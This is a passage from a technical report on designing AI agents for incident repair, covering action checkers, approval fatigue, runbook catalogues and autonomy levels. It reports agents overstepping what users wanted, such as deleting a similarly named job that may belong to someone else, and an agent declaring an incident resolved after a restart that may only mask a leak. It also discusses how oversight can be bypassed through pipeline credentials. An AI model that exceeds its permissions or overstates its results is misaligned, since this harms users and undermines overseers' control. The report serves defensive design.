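A model can also review an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of check for a coding agent, so its results are only indirect evidence for incident repair. A fast first pass blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the check covers both the script and the short command that starts it.

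The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one logged incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. A remediation agent could make the same mistake with two similarly named deployments.

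Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the checking model, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action. Google similarly requires the agent that writes a program to be isolated from the one that tests or reviews it (Papapanagiotou et al.). For incidents, this suggests that an approval screen should not rely on a summary from the agent that proposed the repair.

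### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The best measurements of how people respond to an agent's permission prompts come from Anthropic, which sells the tool it measured. They cover coding, so they too are evidence from a field other than incident repair.

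Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone prove little about how carefully users reviewed the commands, because most of the commands were probably safe and deserved approval.

The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and during each session the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

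The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers protecting their own payment system might be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated and weren't working in the middle of the night, which may have made them more careful than engineers handling a real incident.

Adding the human reviewers to the automatic check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0%), and the reviewers caught six of those, so together they would have missed 110 (10.4%). This is evidence against using routine approval of single commands as a second safeguard, at least when reviewers receive many prompts.

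Reviewers seem to examine plans more closely. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect taste, since a user can reject a safe plan for being inelegant. Still, a plan gives the reviewer something to disagree with before the agent begins work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly expect line-by-line code review to decline into rubber-stamping as the volume of code grows, and want engineers to review designs and policies instead. Approving a runbook in advance is a review of this kind.

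Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is consistent with the experiment only if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention to each one. In SREGym, agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before their first change. If an engineer had to approve each of them, two or three incidents would produce more than 50 requests. After 50 requests, the testers in the experiment caught only one dangerous command in 20. If the agent's credentials limit its reads to safe ones, those can run without approval, and the engineer reviews only the few proposed changes to the service.

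The shop could also test its reviewers by occasionally showing them a bad proposal, such as a rollback to the wrong revision, that the software would never execute. It should do this during drills, because a fake proposal in a real outage would waste time the engineer needs for the repair.

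## How do working systems combine the two designs?

An agent can have great freedom at one stage of an incident and very little at another, so a team can combine the two designs. There are at least four ways to do this, and a company may use several at once.

### Broad reading with narrow writing

In the simplest combination, the agent writes its own read commands and runs them with read-only credentials. Once it has a likely cause, it picks a repair from a short catalogue, and a separate program checks the repair and runs it. At the online shop, the agent could compare revisions of `checkout` and query last week's memory use with commands it wrote itself, but it could change the service only through `set_memory_limit` or `roll_back_release`.

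Bilal and colleagues recommend this arrangement for network operations. They would let an agent act alone only on low-impact changes that a program can verify well. They base their recommendation on studies of network outages, not on a trial of agents.

Broad read access helps most when a fault involves more than one system. In an example from Microsoft, an inventory application runs on Azure but keeps its data in an AWS database. When requests start failing, the agent reads the application's logs and recent versions in Azure, then the database's metrics in AWS. It needs no permission to change the application or the database.

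Microsoft also publishes a guide to a strict version of this design, in which the agent runs no commands on a Windows web server. The server's owners collect logs, events and performance figures in a central store, and the agent queries the copies. The weak point is that the store may lack the evidence the agent needs. By default, Azure records the server's processor and disk load but does not centrally collect details of which web requests failed. If nobody turned on that collection before the incident, the agent can't get the details during it. Collection can also stop unnoticed, and a search for errors then finds none even if errors occurred. The guide therefore adds a check for machines that have not reported for ten minutes.

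A system can gather a wide range of diagnostic data without generating its own commands. Google's Investigation Dashboards run more than a hundred prewritten checks and let an engineer start a repair from a linked playbook. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut the mean time to mitigate by roughly 44% for the incidents they support. Product teams had probably already written good checks for those incidents, and the paper does not describe the comparison group.

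### A catalogue first, then supervised commands

An agent with a narrow catalogue will sometimes find a fault that nothing in the catalogue can repair. In the second combination, the agent may then write its own command. The control software attaches a diff, and an engineer approves or rejects the command. If the engineer approves it, the agent receives permission for that one change.

The earlier invented example, in which free commands were right about 48% of the time on incidents outside the catalogue, shows what this could gain per 1,000 incidents:

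| | Resolved | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue alone | 540 | 60 |
| Free commands alone | about 618 | about 333 |
| Catalogue first, free commands without review | about 708 | about 243 |
| Catalogue first, and a reviewer stops half of the wrong commands | about 708 | about 151 |

Combining the two designs resolves more incidents than using either alone, provided the agent can identify which incidents the runbook catalogue covers and the reviewer doesn't block good repairs.

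The weak point is the review. The catalogue handles the easy incidents, so engineers see proposals only for the hard ones. In this example more than half of those proposals are wrong, so an engineer who approves by habit would usually approve a mistake. But engineers review only 350 proposals per 1,000 incidents, far fewer than if they had to approve every command, and frequent bad proposals may keep them more alert than a long run of harmless ones.

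The agent may also turn to free commands too readily. The control software can require the agent to name the runbooks it rejected and give a reason for each. If the share of free commands rises, the catalogue is probably missing a runbook.

Azure SRE Agent can work roughly this way. Microsoft lets customers attach their own runbooks to specialised agents and move gradually from advice to automation. In another Microsoft demonstration, the agent must restart a database that is holding stale connections, and a hook blocks dangerous commands and permits those on an allowlist. The hook's type is "PostToolUse", which suggests that it runs after the command. If so, it can reject the result but cannot prevent the restart. A team that copies the example should put the allowlist in a check that runs before the command.

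### Changes submitted as code

The agent can also edit the files from which a company builds the service, instead of changing the live service directly. It opens a pull request, automated tests run, an engineer reviews the edit, and the company's usual release pipeline applies it. In the checkout incident, the agent would change 256 back to 512 in the shop's release file. That removes the cause as well as the symptom, and records the change so that engineers can reverse it.

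Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has several such routes. It can open a work item, notify a team, or start a workflow in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build and release scripts. These routes suit companies whose rules require a change record or a second person's review.

Tests, review and release delay the repair. If they take 40 minutes, customers can't make payments during that time. The release may also include other edits that engineers have merged since the last one, so a one-line repair can introduce untested code during an outage. To act faster, Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to rely heavily on feature flags, settings that turn off a piece of code immediately. They also want AI systems to write and deploy small patches.

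The shop's agent can restore the live memory limit with a narrow tool, then open a pull request for the release file. It should open the pull request promptly, because some companies run a controller that keeps the cluster identical to the files and would put the limit back to 256 MiB within minutes.

The pipeline's own credentials are a less obvious problem. An agent with read-only access to the cluster can still change production if it can start a workflow that runs as an administrator. If it can also edit the workflow or merge its own pull requests, it effectively has an unrestricted shell with a short delay. The team should therefore prevent both, and vet each workflow the agent can start as it would a runbook.

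### Turning a repair into a runbook

The fourth combination uses free commands to extend the catalogue. When an agent or engineer solves a new problem without a runbook, reviewers turn the successful repair into one for the next time.

Suppose the shop's catalogue has a rollback runbook but nothing that changes memory limits. The faulty release of `checkout` also contains an urgent security fix, so a rollback would be unwise. The agent writes its own commands, an engineer approves each change, and payments recover. The log contains three commands:

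```
kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout --namespace=shop

kubectl set resources deployment/checkout --namespace=shop \
  -c=checkout --limits=memory=512Mi

kubectl rollout status deployment/checkout --namespace=shop --timeout=10m
```

Someone first has to work out which commands helped. Here the containers ran out of memory again after the restart, so the restart doesn't belong in the runbook. When engineers make the repair, the record may be scattered across chat messages, incident notes and command-line entries. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a Google system that uses these sources to reconstruct what people did and which explanations they considered. Google uses the reconstructions to improve its playbooks and to train and test its agents.

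Next, the values have to become parameters or rules. The word `checkout` appears twice in the second command, once as the deployment and once as the container inside it. A program that replaced both with one parameter would produce a runbook that works for `checkout` but fails for any deployment whose container has a different name. The figure 512 should not become a free parameter either. It was right because the service had run well with it before, so the runbook should look up the old limit. A draft might read:

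```
name: restore_memory_limit
parameters:
  deployment:   one of [checkout]
  incident_id:  text of the form INC-000000
values the program looks up:
  container:    the container that ran out of memory
  old_limit:    its limit in the last revision that ran for a full day
preconditions:
  - the incident is open and concerns this deployment
  - the container ran out of memory in the past 15 minutes
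  - its current limit is lower than old_limit
  - the cluster has enough free memory for the rollout
  - no other change to this deployment is in progress
command:
  kubectl set resources deployment/{deployment} --namespace=shop
    -c={container} --limits=memory={old_limit}
success:
  - all pods are ready within 10 minutes
  - no container runs out of memory for 60 minutes, with traffic
    at least half of what it was at the alert
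follow-up:  open a pull request for the release file
owner:      payments team
source:     INC-204417
expires:    90 days after the last successful test
```

The list of deployments contains only `checkout` because that is the only one the shop has any evidence for. The shop can add `cart` after testing it.

The tests should include cases in which the runbook must not run:

| Test | Correct result |
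|---|---|
| A release cuts the limit from 512 to 256 MiB | The program restores 512 MiB and payments recover |
| The new code leaks memory, but the limit has not changed | The program refuses, because the limit did not fall |
| The agent calls the runbook again after it has worked | The program refuses, because the limit is already back |
| The machines have no room for larger pods | The program refuses and calls an engineer |

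The team can also replay past incidents to check whether the preconditions would have let the runbook run when a different repair was correct. This takes little effort because it needs only old logs and metrics.

An engineer from the payments team and one who looks after the cluster then review the runbook, using the test results and the original log. At first the agent may use it only with approval. The owner is responsible for keeping it correct. If the runbook expires, the agent can still suggest it but can no longer run it.

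Expiry dates also create work. The AWS team that D'Antonio and Xie studied ended with 80 documentation files. If each were a runbook with a 90-day limit, the team would have about six to renew each week, and people would soon approve renewals without checking the runbooks. It makes more sense to rerun the tests automatically and notify the owner only when a test fails or the service's design has changed.

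The biggest danger in this combination is that a team may promote a repair that only appeared to work. In an example from Microsoft, a service's memory use has been climbing since 1:30 a.m., and an alert fires at 3:47. The agent recalls that a restart resolved a similar incident and proposes another. Afterwards memory use is at 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved. But a service with a memory leak would look the same a few minutes after a restart. The agent is using a remembered fix as an unreviewed runbook, and each apparent success reinforces it.

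Other systems automate part of this process. KubeIntellect adds a generated tool to its catalogue once the tool passes a sandbox test. *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release* (dchelupati, 2026) reports that the agent's own developers at Microsoft use it to turn investigations into reusable knowledge. Google's playbook-writing agents also revise old playbooks based on how engineers use them during incidents, but Malesevic and Heiser do not say who approves the results.

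CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, forecasts that agents will often improve a company's pre-approved procedures on their own. An improved procedure is a new one, so the runbook is no longer vetted unless someone reviews the change.

### What moves an action up Google's levels

A new runbook that starts under human approval may later run without it. Google's autonomy levels describe that progression, with people handing over one task at a time (Papapanagiotou and colleagues):

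| Level | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct a repair of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The requirements grow with each level. To reach L1, a team mostly needs investigation tools that people use. For L2, it needs confidence that the agent identifies and proposes the right actions, as well as a safe way to carry them out. L3 is the critical step because nobody reviews a change before it happens. Google promotes an agent only for specific, well-bounded situations, after a sustained and statistically significant record of success against expert-verified answers. L4 also requires the agent to plan several steps,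 watch their effects, and try something else or roll back if they fail.

A promotion therefore depends on the quality of the answers used for testing, which Google grades Bronze, Silver or Gold. Simple rules produce the Bronze answers, programs produce the Silver ones, and experts verify the Gold ones. Google calibrates the Silver answers against Gold. An agent that agrees with a wrong Bronze answer looks correct, so Google regularly has people review a varied sample of incidents to estimate how often the agent is really right.

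Collecting enough evidence takes a long time when incidents are rare. To be 95% confident that the agent is right at least 95% of the time, the shop would need 59 correct proposals in a row. If memory limits cause an incident once a week, that would take more than a year. Replaying old incidents is faster, but it tests only the agent's choice, not the repair itself.

It is harder to establish a record of success for freely written commands, because each one may be unlike the last. A team could group commands by type, such as "changes to a memory limit", but it would then have defined most of a narrow tool. The fourth combination turns a one-off command into an action that can be repeated and tracked, which is a strong practical argument for it.

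L4 is harder to classify, but an L4 agent would presumably arrange registered actions into new sequences without writing its own scripts. Google describes L4 as covering incidents that simple playbooks do not, and it requires every agent to make its changes through Actus, Google's separate control program.

### The survey's levels and its evidence

Google's levels specify who approves and acts, but not which actions the agent can express. Bilal and colleagues include the tools in their definition of each level:

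Aₖ = (readₖ, writeₖ, gatesₖ)

Gates are the checks the agent cannot bypass. The survey also divides write tools into those that propose a change and those that execute one. In these terms, the first combination has many read tools and few write tools. The second uses a stronger gate for free commands than for runbooks. The third gives the agent tools for proposing changes but none for executing them directly. The fourth uses a lighter gate for a repair once people have reviewed and tested it.

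The survey has four levels. The last column shows how many of its 13 operational systems fall into each:

| Level | Tools | Gates | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summaries | Citations, removal of sensitive data, rate limits | 1 |
| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools, such as maps of which service depends on which | Conclusions must cite tool output, and the agent must stop or escalate when unsure | 7 |
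| Planner and executor | Also drafts of changes, and a few approved actions | Limited permissions, policy checks, tests of the change, a rollback plan | 5 |
| Closed loop | Continuous reading, and actions within a narrow range | Automatic rollback, constant monitoring, regular audits | 0 |

Evidence is much stronger for the systems at the top of this table, which only read and diagnose. Six of these eight have some connection to production, compared with one of the five that propose or make changes. None of the 13 has been tested on the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back.

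This finding means that a team giving an agent write access today has little published experience to rely on, and less than a team giving it read access. It does not show that agents are bad at repairs. The sample is small, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies describe some systems only in engineering reports or not at all. The study also did not have two people classify each system independently.

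Bilal and colleagues also propose a score to help decide whether a change may run at a given level:

Risk = α · blast + β · novelty + γ · (1 − coverage)

Here "blast" estimates how much the change could affect, "novelty" is the change's distance from changes known to be safe, and "coverage" is how thoroughly tests exercise what it touches. The team sets the weights α, β and γ, and the change may run only if the score is below the limit for that level.

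Suppose every weight is 1 and the repair of `checkout` has a blast score of 0.3. The repair scores 1.9 as a new command (novelty 0.8, coverage 0.2) and 0.5 as a tested runbook (novelty 0.1, coverage 0.9), though both make the same change to the cluster. The score falls because people know more about the change. That is a good reason to relax approval, but a badly chosen weight could let familiarity outweigh a large blast radius. Nobody has yet calibrated the proposed formula on real incidents.

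### Google and Microsoft compared

The two companies' published designs differ most in how an agent changes a live service:

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent makes changes | Mitigations from a curated registry | `az`, kubectl and other general tools |
| Main protection | Checks built into the control program, such as spare capacity | Permissions, approval, and a few blocked operations |
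| How autonomy grows | By situation, after tests against verified answers | By resource group and response plan, as the customer comes to trust the agent |
| Who decides | Google's own reliability engineers | Each customer's administrators |

Both designs give agents wide access to evidence, start with human approval, check the result of a repair, and keep a record of what the agent did. In both, the agent should also have its own identity. Microsoft announced at its Ignite 2026 conference that Azure SRE Agent would get one in Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

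Google and Microsoft both mix the two designs. Google's engineers can investigate through a general command-line assistant, and its agents draw on a growing library of skills, but a mitigation such as draining traffic must pass the central safety check (Papapanagiotou et al.). Google also keeps existing automation where it works without AI (Malesevic and Heiser). Microsoft keeps prepared response plans for known incidents.

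Differences in setting probably explain much of the rest. Google's agents work on infrastructure that Google built, so Google can require every tool to offer a dry run and knows what "enough spare capacity" means for its own servers. It also has thousands of past incidents for testing.

Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of its agents internally, but since March 2026 it has also sold the product to any Azure customer (Microsoft). It cannot know whether a restart is safe for a particular customer's payment system. Its customers do share the standard command-line programs and Azure's permission system, so it makes sense to build on those and leave the judgement to the customer. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* recommends starting with read-only access and granting more "after you trust the agent's behavior". Each customer has to decide how much trust is enough and write any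 capacity check it wants.

Microsoft's newest features expand what the agent can read more than what it can change. The read-first Google Cloud connector and its AWS counterpart are in public preview. A new version of the agent inside Azure Container Apps, a service for running containers, can propose repairs but cannot change anything. It works under the user's own identity and asks before it reads (Microsoft).

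The AWS connector, which uses tools from AWS's own server for agents, is broader. *Announcing AWS with Azure SRE Agent* (dbandaru, 2026) reports that an earlier connection to that server offered 23 tools, which could call any of more than 15,000 AWS operations and also run prewritten operational workflows. That connection therefore offered both a catalogue of workflows and a nearly unlimited interface.

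Customers can connect several AWS accounts, each with its own permissions, but all the connections share one set of tool and approval settings (Microsoft). If an administrator turns off approval for a tool so that it can run freely in a test account, the tool can apparently run without approval in the production account too. Only the production account's own permissions then restrict what the tool can do there. AWS's log also records the agent but not the investigation, so the log alone isn't enough to tell which of two simultaneous investigations made a change.

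Microsoft's catalogue of narrow tools became unmanageable while its engineers were still building the agent for their own problems, before it went on general sale, so setting does not explain everything. Google may have avoided this problem because its registry covers a few standard mitigations and AI Operator hands the other incidents to people. But Google has not published the registry's size or the share of incidents AI Operator hands over, so it is hard to tell whether Google has kept a large catalogue manageable or accepts more handovers.
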